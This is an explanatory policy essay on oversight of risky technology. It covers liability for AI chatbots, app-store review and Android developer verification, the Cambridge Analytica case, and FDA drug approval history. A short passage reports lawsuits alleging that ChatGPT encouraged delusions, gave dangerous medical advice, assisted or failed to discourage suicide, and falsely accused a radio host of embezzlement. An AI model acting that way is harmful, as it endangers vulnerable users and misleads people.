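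In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that liability could do more if courts awarded punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. The developer would then pay for that larger risk while it still had money. The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first and reaching a court, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely stand.

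### Is a chatbot a product?

The European Union is making software companies easier to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems that run on the maker's own servers. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive also covers damage to property and the loss of personal data files, and it voids licence terms that exclude this liability. It would not have helped Mortenson, because it does not cover purely financial losses or claims by companies.

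Several of the directive's provisions address weaknesses that Shavell identified. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, the court can presume the defect once the victim shows it is likely. A maker stays liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software. It owes no less if a criminal exploited the defect. But the directive does not require makers to hold enough money to pay. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the resulting harm.

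Liability is less clear when a chatbot simply gives bad advice, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

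In 1991, an American appeals court drew a similar line in a case about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, unlike aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools and which earlier courts had treated as products. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains something and the chart when someone uses it to get a task done.

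In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied this distinction to AI. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which runs an app for talking to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge let product liability claims proceed over defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

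The same month, OpenAI won a case in Georgia under defamation law rather than product law. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because it had warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and partly because the journalist had not believed the story.

American states have found a way around some of these difficulties. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight rely on consumer protection laws, which focus on how a company treats its customers and what it tells them (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). The main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states say ChatGPT has encouraged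 delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data, and Iowa has added a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

The states' suits against OpenAI don't depend on each victim finding a lawyer. The threat is substantial, since the states had used similar arguments against Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also wants rules for the whole AI industry instead of for one company. For now, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims separately, and they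 may reach different answers.

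## How app stores and platforms brought permission back

*The Generative Internet* (Zittrain, 2006) forecast locked-down devices a year before Apple sold its first iPhone. Zittrain called a system "generative" when strangers could build things on it that its makers had never planned. Personal computers were generative because their owners could run anyone's programs without approval from the company that made the operating system.

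Zittrain thought this freedom would undermine itself. A computer that runs any program also runs malicious ones, and as attacks got worse, buyers would come to prefer stability and move to machines that ran only what the manufacturer allowed. Regulators would welcome locked devices because they could put pressure on one company. He believed that if computers had already been locked in 1994, many central uses of the internet would never have developed, because the software behind them would not have reached enough people.

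He urged friends of the open internet to accept some control early to avoid much more later. One of his suggestions was a computer with a "safe" mode for trusted programs and an "experimental" mode for everything else.

The first iPhone, in 2007, ran no outside apps. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, told Newsweek that the phone company did not want its West Coast network to go down because of a faulty app. AT&T, the iPhone's only American carrier, had defended its ban on the Carterfone in much the same way. Apple opened a store for outside apps in July 2008 but allowed only those it had approved.

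*Dr. Generative* (Grimmelmann and Ohm, 2010), a review of Zittrain's later book, accepted his theory but rejected his use of the iPhone as the example of what to avoid. No system is open at every level, they argued, and a restriction in one place can create more freedom elsewhere. The Apple II of 1977, Zittrain's model of an open machine, succeeded partly because it came ready-made instead of as a bag of parts. The iPhone had a full web browser and an app store with three billion downloads. They argued for judging the whole collection of devices and networks, and thought a system that is "generative enough" is acceptable.

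Zittrain was about half right. Locked phones became everyday computers for very many people, and governments put pressure on the companies that control them. But amateurs and newcomers did not disappear. Hundreds of thousands of new developers still join Apple's store every year, and the web and the personal computer remain fairly open. Fear of viruses also does not explain very well why Apple locked the first iPhone. Grimmelmann and Ohm thought Apple did so because a simple, reliable device would sell. Security better explains why users have put up with the lock since then.

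### An app's way into Apple's store

A developer first joins Apple's developer programme, which costs $99 a year and involves an identity check. In 2025 Apple refused more than 138,000 enrolments and admitted over 306,000 new developers, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

The developer then uploads the app with a digital signature that identifies its maker and becomes invalid if anyone alters the file. Automated tools scan the app, and human reviewers judge it against guidelines on privacy, security, payments and content. If they reject it, the developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. If they approve it, Apple adds its own signature. The iPhone checks for a valid signature before it runs any app, so a developer can't skip the review and post the app on a website, except where the law requires Apple to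 allow it.

After release, Apple can also remove an app from the store or close the developer's account. It closed 193,000 developer accounts in 2025 over fraud concerns. Jobs confirmed in 2008 that Apple could disable an app on phones that already had it. Google has a similar power and used it in 2011 to delete malicious apps from the phones of people who had downloaded them from its store. Recall therefore works better for apps than for pills, since it reaches copies that customers already own.

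Apple's reviewers evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025, up from 7.7 million the year before, and rejected over 2 million. The second figure counts rejected submissions rather than harmful apps. Nearly 800,000 of the rejections were updates, and one app can fail several times before it passes. Apple attributes 443,000 rejections to privacy violations, 371,000 to spam, copying or misleading users, and 22,000 to hidden features. Even if none of these overlap, they account for well under half the total. The rest presumably include apps that crash, lack information or break Apple's payment rules, which protect Apple's income more than users' safety.

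The reviews are also quick. At a trial in 2021, an Apple manager testified that about 500 reviewers handled some 100,000 submissions a week. That is 200 each, or 12 minutes per submission in a 40-hour week. By 2025 the average was about 175,000 submissions a week, and Apple says machine learning helps its staff keep up.

An app can change after it passes a short inspection before release. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then turned into tools for financial fraud. Catching these apps depends on monitoring after release, so review is only one part of Apple's defences.

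Apple's review process still appears to let scams through. In an internal message made public at the 2021 trial, the head of one of Apple's anti-fraud teams compared the process to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight". The same year, the Washington Post examined the store's 1,000 highest-grossing apps and judged nearly 2 percent of them to be scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from customers. Many sold overpriced subscriptions. Apple earns a commission on such sales, which gives it a conflict of interest, although a reputation for fraud would hurt it in the long run.

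### Android adds an identity check

Google, by contrast, let developers publish without prior review when it opened its Android store in 2008. It had added automated scanning by 2012 and human reviewers by 2015. Android users could also install apps from other stores or directly from a website, known as sideloading, after changing a setting and dismissing a warning. Developers could therefore still release Android apps without Google's permission if their users were willing to take these extra steps.

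Google now wants to know who makes those apps too. Forsythe (2026), Google's product manager for app safety, justified the change in *Android developer verification* by citing an internal analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on the company's own store, Google Play. Google aims to stop criminals from returning under a new name each time it removes one of their apps.

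Developers verify their identity, usually pay $25, and register each app, but Google does not inspect what the app does. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares the process to an airport ID check, which is separate from the search of the bags. Students and hobbyists can skip the fee and the ID if they share their apps with only a small number of devices.

Enforcement began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google (2025) originally planned to cover any app that people in those countries installed on a certified device, meaning one that Google has approved to carry its software. Before enforcement began, Google (2026) limited the first phase to installations through seven large stores, including its own and Samsung's. Apps from websites or links in text messages, the sources that most worried Google, face the new check only later.

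Google will start rolling out developer verification worldwide in January 2027 with the same seven distributors, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Over several months, Google will add every other source, including sideloaded apps and open-source collections. Registered apps already make up over 99 percent of Android installs, by Google's count. Google has also raised the device limit for hobbyists from 20 to 50.

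Users can still install unregistered apps, but they must first find a setting meant for developers, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay is meant to stop scammers who stay on a call with a frightened victim and talk them through installing a fake banking app. Programmers who install apps from a computer with Android's developer tools don't have to wait (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*).

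This is quite close to the two-mode computer that Zittrain proposed in 2006, which had a safe default mode that users could choose to leave. One difference is that he would have confined suspect programs to their own part of the machine, whereas Android's setting mainly controls whether they can be installed.

### The objections to registration

F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source Android apps, has been among the most vocal opponents of Google's registration rule. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one of its board members warned of a "choke point". F-Droid distributes the work of volunteers, and registration ties each app's identifier to a developer who holds its signing key. F-Droid told Android Authority that it could neither take over the volunteers' app identities nor force them to register, and that the rule would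 end the project.

So far it has not. In September 2026 F-Droid announced a rewritten version 2.0, its biggest update in ten years (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). Google has since published a guide for registering apps on open-source collections. But F-Droid was not among the first seven stores, so the test will come in 2027. The 99 percent figure is little reassurance for F-Droid, because counting installs gives almost no weight to a tool that a few thousand people depend on.

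The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is more worried about governments. In 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, at least partly because of threats from the US government, and Google quickly removed similar apps. The EFF argues that a company's power to block apps invites authorities to use it, and that a database of developers invites demands for the names in it. The EFF is repeating, after seeing it happen, a point Zittrain made about regulators twenty years earlier. Someone who writes software that helps dissidents avoid surveillance might reasonably refuse to show Google a passport.

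Critics also doubt that the check will improve security much. Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, a campaign page with an open letter signed by 71 organisations, argues that malware authors can register while many honest developers can't or won't. A commentator it quotes adds that scammers already buy verified accounts from other developers. These are good reasons to expect some malware to get through, but the check still makes it harder for criminals to return, because they need a new stolen identity after every removal instead of just a new email address. Nobody yet knows how much harder, and a few weeks of enforcement at the largest stores is too little evidence to tell.

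### Where unwanted apps come from

Google's figure of 90 is hard to interpret because Forsythe does not say whether it compares the number of malicious apps, the number of installations, or the malicious share of either. Google also decides what counts as malware and has a commercial interest in its store looking safe.

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) measured unwanted apps on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. It used records from the security company behind Norton antivirus, where two of the three researchers worked. Unwanted apps included both malware and lesser nuisances such as aggressive advertising software. The records showed which program had installed each app, so the researchers could trace unwanted apps to their source. Between 10 and 24 percent of devices encountered at least one unwanted app, depending on how strict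 the definition was.

Google Play ranked as the best defended of the sources, and rival stores were about five times as risky on average. Downloads from websites were rare and riskier still. This supports Google's claim that Play is safer but suggests a far smaller gap, at least for rival stores. Both figures may be right, since they are years apart and one leaves out apps that are merely a nuisance.

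Google Play was also the source of 67 percent of unwanted installations, because 87 percent of all installations came through it. Rival stores supplied 5.7 percent of all installations and just over 10 percent of the unwanted ones. If those proportions still hold, even a perfect check on every outside source would miss two thirds of unwanted installations. Counting installations understates the value of the check in one respect, because a fake banking app that empties someone's account does far more damage than an app that shows too many advertisements. But better review inside Google Play would probably do more to reduce nuisance apps.

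### What private gates cost

For years Apple and Google took a standard 30 percent of digital sales made through their stores, with lower rates for some developers. In 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to Fortnite to avoid the charge. Apple and Google removed the game, and Epic sued them. Most app makers need to reach both iPhone and Android users, so neither company had much reason to fear that developers would leave, and Manne's comparison with a landlord therefore fits badly here.

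Epic did much better against Google than against Apple. A jury found in 2023 that Google had built an illegal monopoly, and in October 2024 the judge ordered it to distribute rival stores through Google Play. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Epic and Google then reached a settlement under which Google planned to let outside stores register and become easier to install. Google also announced lower fees, including 20 percent on purchases in newly installed apps and 10 percent on subscriptions, plus 5 percent in some regions for using Google's billing (Help Net Security, *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute*).

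The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Third-party app stores coming to Google Play next week* (2026), and the programme to distribute rival stores took effect in the United States on 22 July. American Android users can now get competing stores from Google's store, as Liu and Gedlu (2026) point out in *Challengers Approach*. Within about six months, the same apps may need Google's identity check wherever users get them. Developers can choose among stores under the court order, but only Google runs the identity register.

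The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, and requires them to allow outside app stores. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes Apple's response. After the European Commission named it a gatekeeper in 2023, Apple agreed to admit other stores but introduced a fee of 50 euro cents for each first annual installation above one million. A free app with three million users could therefore owe a million euros a year without earning anything. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros for restricting how developers told customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

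On 1 October 2026, Apple replaced the installation fee with a 5 percent commission on digital sales in apps from outside its store. Apps inside the store pay 26 percent if they use Apple's payment system and 20 percent if they use another. Apple (2026) said the new terms settled its disagreements with the Commission on these matters. It still checks every outside app before an iPhone will run it, in a narrower review called notarization. Europe has thus partly separated the security check from the store, although Apple still runs both. Whether this produces real competition is not yet clear.

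Refusals are harder to assess than fees because the public rarely hears about rejected apps. The ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, lists a game that criticised Apple's labour practices and a 2012 app that compiled reports of American drone strikes, both of which Apple kept out. It also lists Fortnite, which is a weaker example because its developer, Epic, had deliberately broken the rules. Until 2024 Apple also barred programs that imitate old games consoles. After Apple allowed them, one written largely by a single developer soon topped the download charts. Millions of people had evidently wanted these legal, harmless programs, which had been unavailable on their phones for over fifteen years.

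### Does control reduce invention?

Kevin Boudreau's *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010) compares two ways to open a platform, using data from 1990 to 2004 on 21 systems for handheld computers, the forerunners of smartphones. A platform's owner can let outside companies build devices for the system while keeping control of it, or can give up some of that control. Letting outside companies build devices was associated with up to five times as many new devices. Also giving up some control was associated with a further increase about a tenth as large.

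This favours Grimmelmann and Ohm's view that partial openness is enough. An app store that admits almost everyone but keeps the final say may capture most of the benefit. The study is a limited guide to Apple, since it covered hardware makers and none of the systems dominated its users' lives as phones now do. An owner competing with twenty others has good reason to treat its partners well. Giving up control might bring larger gains where the owner has no such reason, but Boudreau's data could not be used to test that.

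His second study, *Let a Thousand Flowers Bloom?* (2012), covered software for handheld computers between 1999 and 2004. More developers brought more kinds of software, mainly because they differed in what they knew and cared about. But later arrivals made less appealing programs. When many developers made similar programs, each had less reason to improve its own. This crowding outweighed the benefits of having other developers around, so adding developers reduced the incentive to innovate on average.

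This evidence suggests that Apple's 371,000 rejections for copying, spam and deception did fairly little harm, and turning away the hundredth copy of a popular game may even do some good. Rejecting a product unlike any other is the more harmful mistake, and a reviewer with 12 minutes and a rulebook is likely to find such a product hard to classify.

### Facebook opens first and checks later

In May 2007 Facebook invited outside developers to build games, quizzes and other apps that ran inside its site. It did not require prior approval until later. An app could ask its users for information about their friends as well as themselves, though the friends had not installed the app and usually did not know it existed.

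In 2009 Facebook briefly awarded some apps a "verified" badge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, later found that Facebook had done no more to check the security of these apps than it did for other apps.

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, launched a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook estimated that it may have gathered data on as many as 87 million people by also collecting data on the users' friends. Facebook's system allowed this collection, but Kogan broke its rules by giving the data to the company behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

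In April 2014, Facebook stopped new apps from collecting friends' data in this way and began requiring a review for any app that wanted more than basic information. According to Facebook, its reviewers refused Kogan's request for further data within a day. But the company had given existing apps a year to adjust, so his quiz kept the access it already had despite the refusal.

Facebook learned what had happened from a newspaper report in December 2015. It banned the app and asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data. It could cut off access to its own servers immediately, but it could not delete copies stored elsewhere. In March 2018 newspapers reported that some of the data still existed. Facebook then investigated apps from the open years and suspended tens of thousands of them, linked to about 400 developers, although it said many had never got beyond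 testing.

In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, for breaking an earlier privacy agreement. The agency alleged that some developers had kept access to friends' data until 2018, and that Facebook had sometimes enforced its rules according to how much money a developer brought in. The accompanying order requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and to document its decisions.

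This put a check on Facebook's own products as well as those of outside developers, but Facebook runs the check and judges the evidence itself, much as AI companies now do under their own release rules. The order does not let the FTC refuse a launch. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one, Rohit Chopra, objected that it let Facebook decide for itself how much data to collect.

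In 2023 the FTC said that an independent assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme of Meta, formerly Facebook. It proposed barring Meta from releasing any new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied with the order. Meta went to court to stop the proposal.

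## Proof before sale: how drug approval works and what it has cost

The FDA has a broader version of the power the FTC sought over Meta, because it judges each new drug and not only the company's procedures. Congress created this power in 1938 and strengthened it in 1962, both times after a drug disaster.

### Two disasters

Before 1938 American drug companies had something close to permissionless deployment. The FDA could seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs, but nobody had to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance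 and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments without finding out whether it was poisonous. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the rest. One of them found a bottle on a grave in South Carolina, where the dead man's family had left his medicines according to custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six gallons caused all the deaths. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the product because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

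Few cases support precaution as strongly as this one, because some cheap animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have revealed the danger. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act therefore required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected, and the agency could extend that period to at most 180 days.

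The 1938 law did not require a company to show that a drug worked, and it left testing on people almost unsupervised. Both gaps mattered when an American company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, kept asking for more evidence, at first because of reports of nerve damage. While she waited, doctors abroad traced an epidemic of birth defects to the drug. More than 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs in countries that had allowed it, according to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*.

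The drug still caused some harm in the United States. The company had already given over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, as the political scientist David Seidman describes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). About 20,000 Americans took them, including 624 reported as pregnant, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

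Critics of the FDA reply, in a Cato Institute article (2024), that Kelsey had not rejected thalidomide when the news broke and that the agency would probably have approved it eventually. They also quote two drug researchers who thought the stricter 1962 law would not have kept it out, because animal tests at the time could easily have missed the defect. This seems plausible. Delay was the main thing that protected Americans, and it helped because patients in other countries had taken the drug first. Control over human trials is the part of the 1962 law that would most clearly have made a difference, since it would have stopped a company from handing out millions of tablets in the name of research.

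The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris amendments, required companies to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people and to obtain the subjects' consent. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and could no longer start selling it just because the FDA's review deadline had passed. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his hearings in 1959 out of concern about overpriced drugs of doubtful value. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) doubted in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, although that disaster concerned safety, not effectiveness.

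Safety and efficacy are hard to separate, because a risk that is acceptable for a cancer patient can be far too high for someone who can't sleep. An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that if thalidomide cured leukaemia, it would be on the market. In 2006 the FDA approved it for another blood cancer, multiple myeloma, with strict controls to prevent pregnant women from taking it.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

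Suppose a company has a new pill for migraine. It first tests the pill in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results with a detailed plan for human trials. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trials can begin.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 healthy volunteers, who start on very small doses so that researchers can see how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear. In phase 2, perhaps a few hundred people with migraine take the drug so that researchers can look for signs that it works and settle on a dose. Phase 3 often involves several thousand patients. A computer assigns each patient at random to the new pill or to a comparison, which may be a dummy pill, and ideally neither patients nor doctors know who got which. Without these precautions, the company could not tell the drug's effect from ordinary recovery or wishful thinking. Roughly one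 in ten drugs that enter phase 1 is eventually approved.

These phases are an early and rather strict form of staged release. Each exposes more people than the last, and the company or the FDA can stop at any point. Some participants still get hurt. The physician Thomas Hwang (2026), in *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials*, reminded Congress of a 2006 trial in which six healthy volunteers had a catastrophic immune reaction within 90 minutes of a single dose, though earlier animal tests had given no warning. If the company had put the drug straight on sale, as Massengill did with its elixir, more people would have been hurt.

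After phase 3 the company applies for approval. FDA reviewers go through the data, often reanalysing it themselves, and either approve the drug for particular uses with a label that lists the risks, or refuse it and give reasons. They aim to decide on a standard new drug within about ten months of accepting the application, or six months if the drug would be a major advance. Applications grew longer as the standard of proof rose. By Seidman's account, the manufacturer Parke-Davis filed 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000 pages.

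The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval because trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 percent chance of including no one who experiences it. If ten million people later take the drug, about 1,000 will experience it. Manufacturers must pass reports of harm to the FDA, which can order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

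### Why a veto produces more testing

Governments can require companies to test products without having the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that companies behave differently when a government has both powers. They explain clearly why this works for drugs, but doubt that it would transfer easily to frontier AI.

If the company's scientists give the migraine pill a 60 percent chance of working, the company might sell it without the FDA, since a dud can earn good money for years before doctors notice. The FDA requires much stronger evidence, so the company has to pay for a large trial that it would otherwise have skipped. It also has to run the trial as the FDA specifies, because a sloppy one will not get the drug approved. If the rule only required some testing, the company could run a weak trial, file the results and launch anyway.

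The incentive extends beyond a single drug. Patents expire, so drug companies earn most from their newest products and always have more awaiting approval. A company that misleads the FDA about one drug risks a slower and more suspicious review of the next. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that most of the system's cost comes from the trials, and the agency's decision adds little.

Drug approval gives the public knowledge as well as safety. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute, which generally favours tighter regulation of technology companies, concedes that approval requirements also limit competition. A firm that can't afford phase 3 trials usually has to sell its drug to one that can.

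### Two ways to be wrong

An FDA reviewer can approve a drug that is harmful or useless, or can block or delay a drug that would have helped. More evidence reduces both errors but takes time and money. With the same evidence, a stricter standard approves fewer harmful or useless drugs but blocks or delays more helpful ones.

Suppose companies bring 1,000 drugs to their final trials and only 100 of them work. Suppose also that a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time and passes a useless one by chance 2.5 percent of the time, which is the FDA's usual threshold. If the FDA requires one successful trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones reach the market, so about a fifth of the approved drugs do nothing. If it requires two, probably no more than one useless drug gets through, but the number of working drugs falls to 81, and patients have to wait for the second trial.

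The answer depends heavily on how many of the drugs are assumed to work. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, fewer than 3 percent of those that passed a single trial would be useless, and a second trial would be much harder to justify.

### The drugs that came late or never

Peltzman made the first serious attempt to measure the losses caused by the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, he built a simple model of drug introductions based on the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model tracked the years before 1962 well, including a slump from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. For the years after the law, it predicted about 41 a year, and he attributed the whole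 shortfall to the law.

A drop in new drugs could be a benefit if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors into prescribing bad drugs, demand for a new drug would fall as doctors learned how well it worked. He found little difference between demand soon after launch and demand four years later, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs, but cost $300 million to $400 million a year through the loss of drugs and information, plus about $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net effect to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

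The weakest step is the assumption that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. Most migraines go away whatever the patient takes, and a doctor with forty patients can't easily tell a useless pill from a mildly useful one. Seidman notes that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments and that they relied heavily on what manufacturers told them. The FDA also reviewed the drugs it had allowed between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had ruled on most of 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. The review shows that doctors could go on prescribing ineffective products for a long time, but it does not refute Peltzman outright, because many of these products were combinations of older ingredients, which his count of new drugs left out.

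Other critics questioned the cause of the decline. The law and the thalidomide scare came at the same time, and a model fitted to 15 years of earlier data can't separate their effects. The scare gave companies and doctors everywhere good reason to become more careful. The number of new drugs per research dollar also dropped in Britain during the 1960s, though only about half as steeply as in the United States, which suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but by less than Peltzman thought. FDA officials argued in the 1970s that the flow of really important drugs had hardly changed.

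William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that the United States lagged well behind. Critics called this the drug lag. Untreated high blood pressure causes strokes, yet the FDA approved no new medicines for it between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

The lag also had hidden benefits. Wardell's best-known example was practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain that he thought might save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell was still right about the class of drugs, since others of the same type proved safe and valuable.

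The drug lag has since reversed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in exchange for meeting review deadlines, and approval times fell sharply. According to Hwang, 32 of the 46 new drugs the FDA approved in 2025 reached patients in the United States before patients in any other country. This suggests that a strict review process with enough staff can be faster than a looser one with too few.

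Covid-19 vaccines are the most striking case of faster approval. Pfizer still had to prove that its vaccine worked, and tested it on about 44,000 people. It applied on 20 November 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use three weeks later. Most of the time saved came from overlapping the trial phases and from manufacturing doses before the results were in, which governments paid for. The working paper *Peltzman Revisited* describes the net benefits of the accelerated approvals as unprecedented.

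Critics now worry more about cost. Tufts University estimated the average cost of bringing a drug to market, including failed drugs and the cost of capital, at about $1 billion for the 1990s and early 2000s and $2.6 billion for the following decade. Econlib, an economics site that favours free markets, extrapolates to at least $8 billion today, which is probably too high. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used companies' public accounts and found a median of just under $1 billion for drugs approved between 2009 and 2018. Companies would want to run some trials even without the FDA, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much they would still spend.

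### The harmful drugs that got through

The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. A trial published the next year showed more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking an older painkiller, but its maker, Merck, argued that the older drug might protect the heart. The label carried no warning about the heart attacks until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it, and researchers including David Graham of the FDA estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

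Some researchers suspected that the 1992 deadlines had made mistakes like this more likely. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched up in the last two months before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about five times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times, although withdrawals are so rare that the true figure could have been anywhere from just over one to 28. Their odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning were about four times as high. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by their main conclusion.

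Downing and colleagues (2017) studied the 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Nearly a third of them, 71, later had a significant safety problem, meaning a withdrawal (only three cases), a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety alert. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval. Problems were nearly twice as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline, which supports the findings of Carpenter's team, but they were less frequent among drugs with the quickest reviews. A fast review may mean that the evidence was clear. The risk seems greater when a deadline arrives while reviewers still have doubts.

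Monitoring is meant to find rare harms, so a new warning is not necessarily a failure. The follow-up research is more worrying. Moore and Furberg (2014) examined the 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which it had required 85 further studies. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of those requirements. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little to gain from a study that may uncover a problem, and the FDA can't threaten to withhold an approval it has already given. The AI Now Institute describes the agency's power as greatest just before approval, with a "significant drop" afterwards. Withdrawing a drug also means taking it away from patients and doctors who believe in it.

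### Supplements, where the FDA must prove harm

The FDA also oversees dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills, but a 1994 law lets companies sell them without showing that they are safe or that they work. A company that introduces a new ingredient must usually notify the agency 75 days ahead, but it doesn't need approval. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the FDA has to show that the product poses a significant or unreasonable risk.

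Ephedra, a herbal stimulant, became a popular ingredient in diet pills. After receiving reports of heart attacks and strokes, the FDA proposed limiting the dose in 1997. Congress's auditors found the evidence too weak to support the proposed limits, and the agency withdrew them in 2000. The leading seller, Metabolife, had told the FDA that it knew of no reports of harm. In 2002 it handed over records of more than 13,000 health complaints, which the law had not required supplement companies to report.

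In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had been taking ephedra, died of heatstroke at spring training. A review of trials, published that year, found that ephedra helped people lose about two pounds a month more than a placebo and doubled or tripled the risk of heart palpitations and psychiatric symptoms. The FDA banned it in 2004. A manufacturer won a court ruling against the ban in 2005, but an appeals court restored it in 2006, nine years after the FDA first proposed limits. A new law that December required companies to report serious harms.

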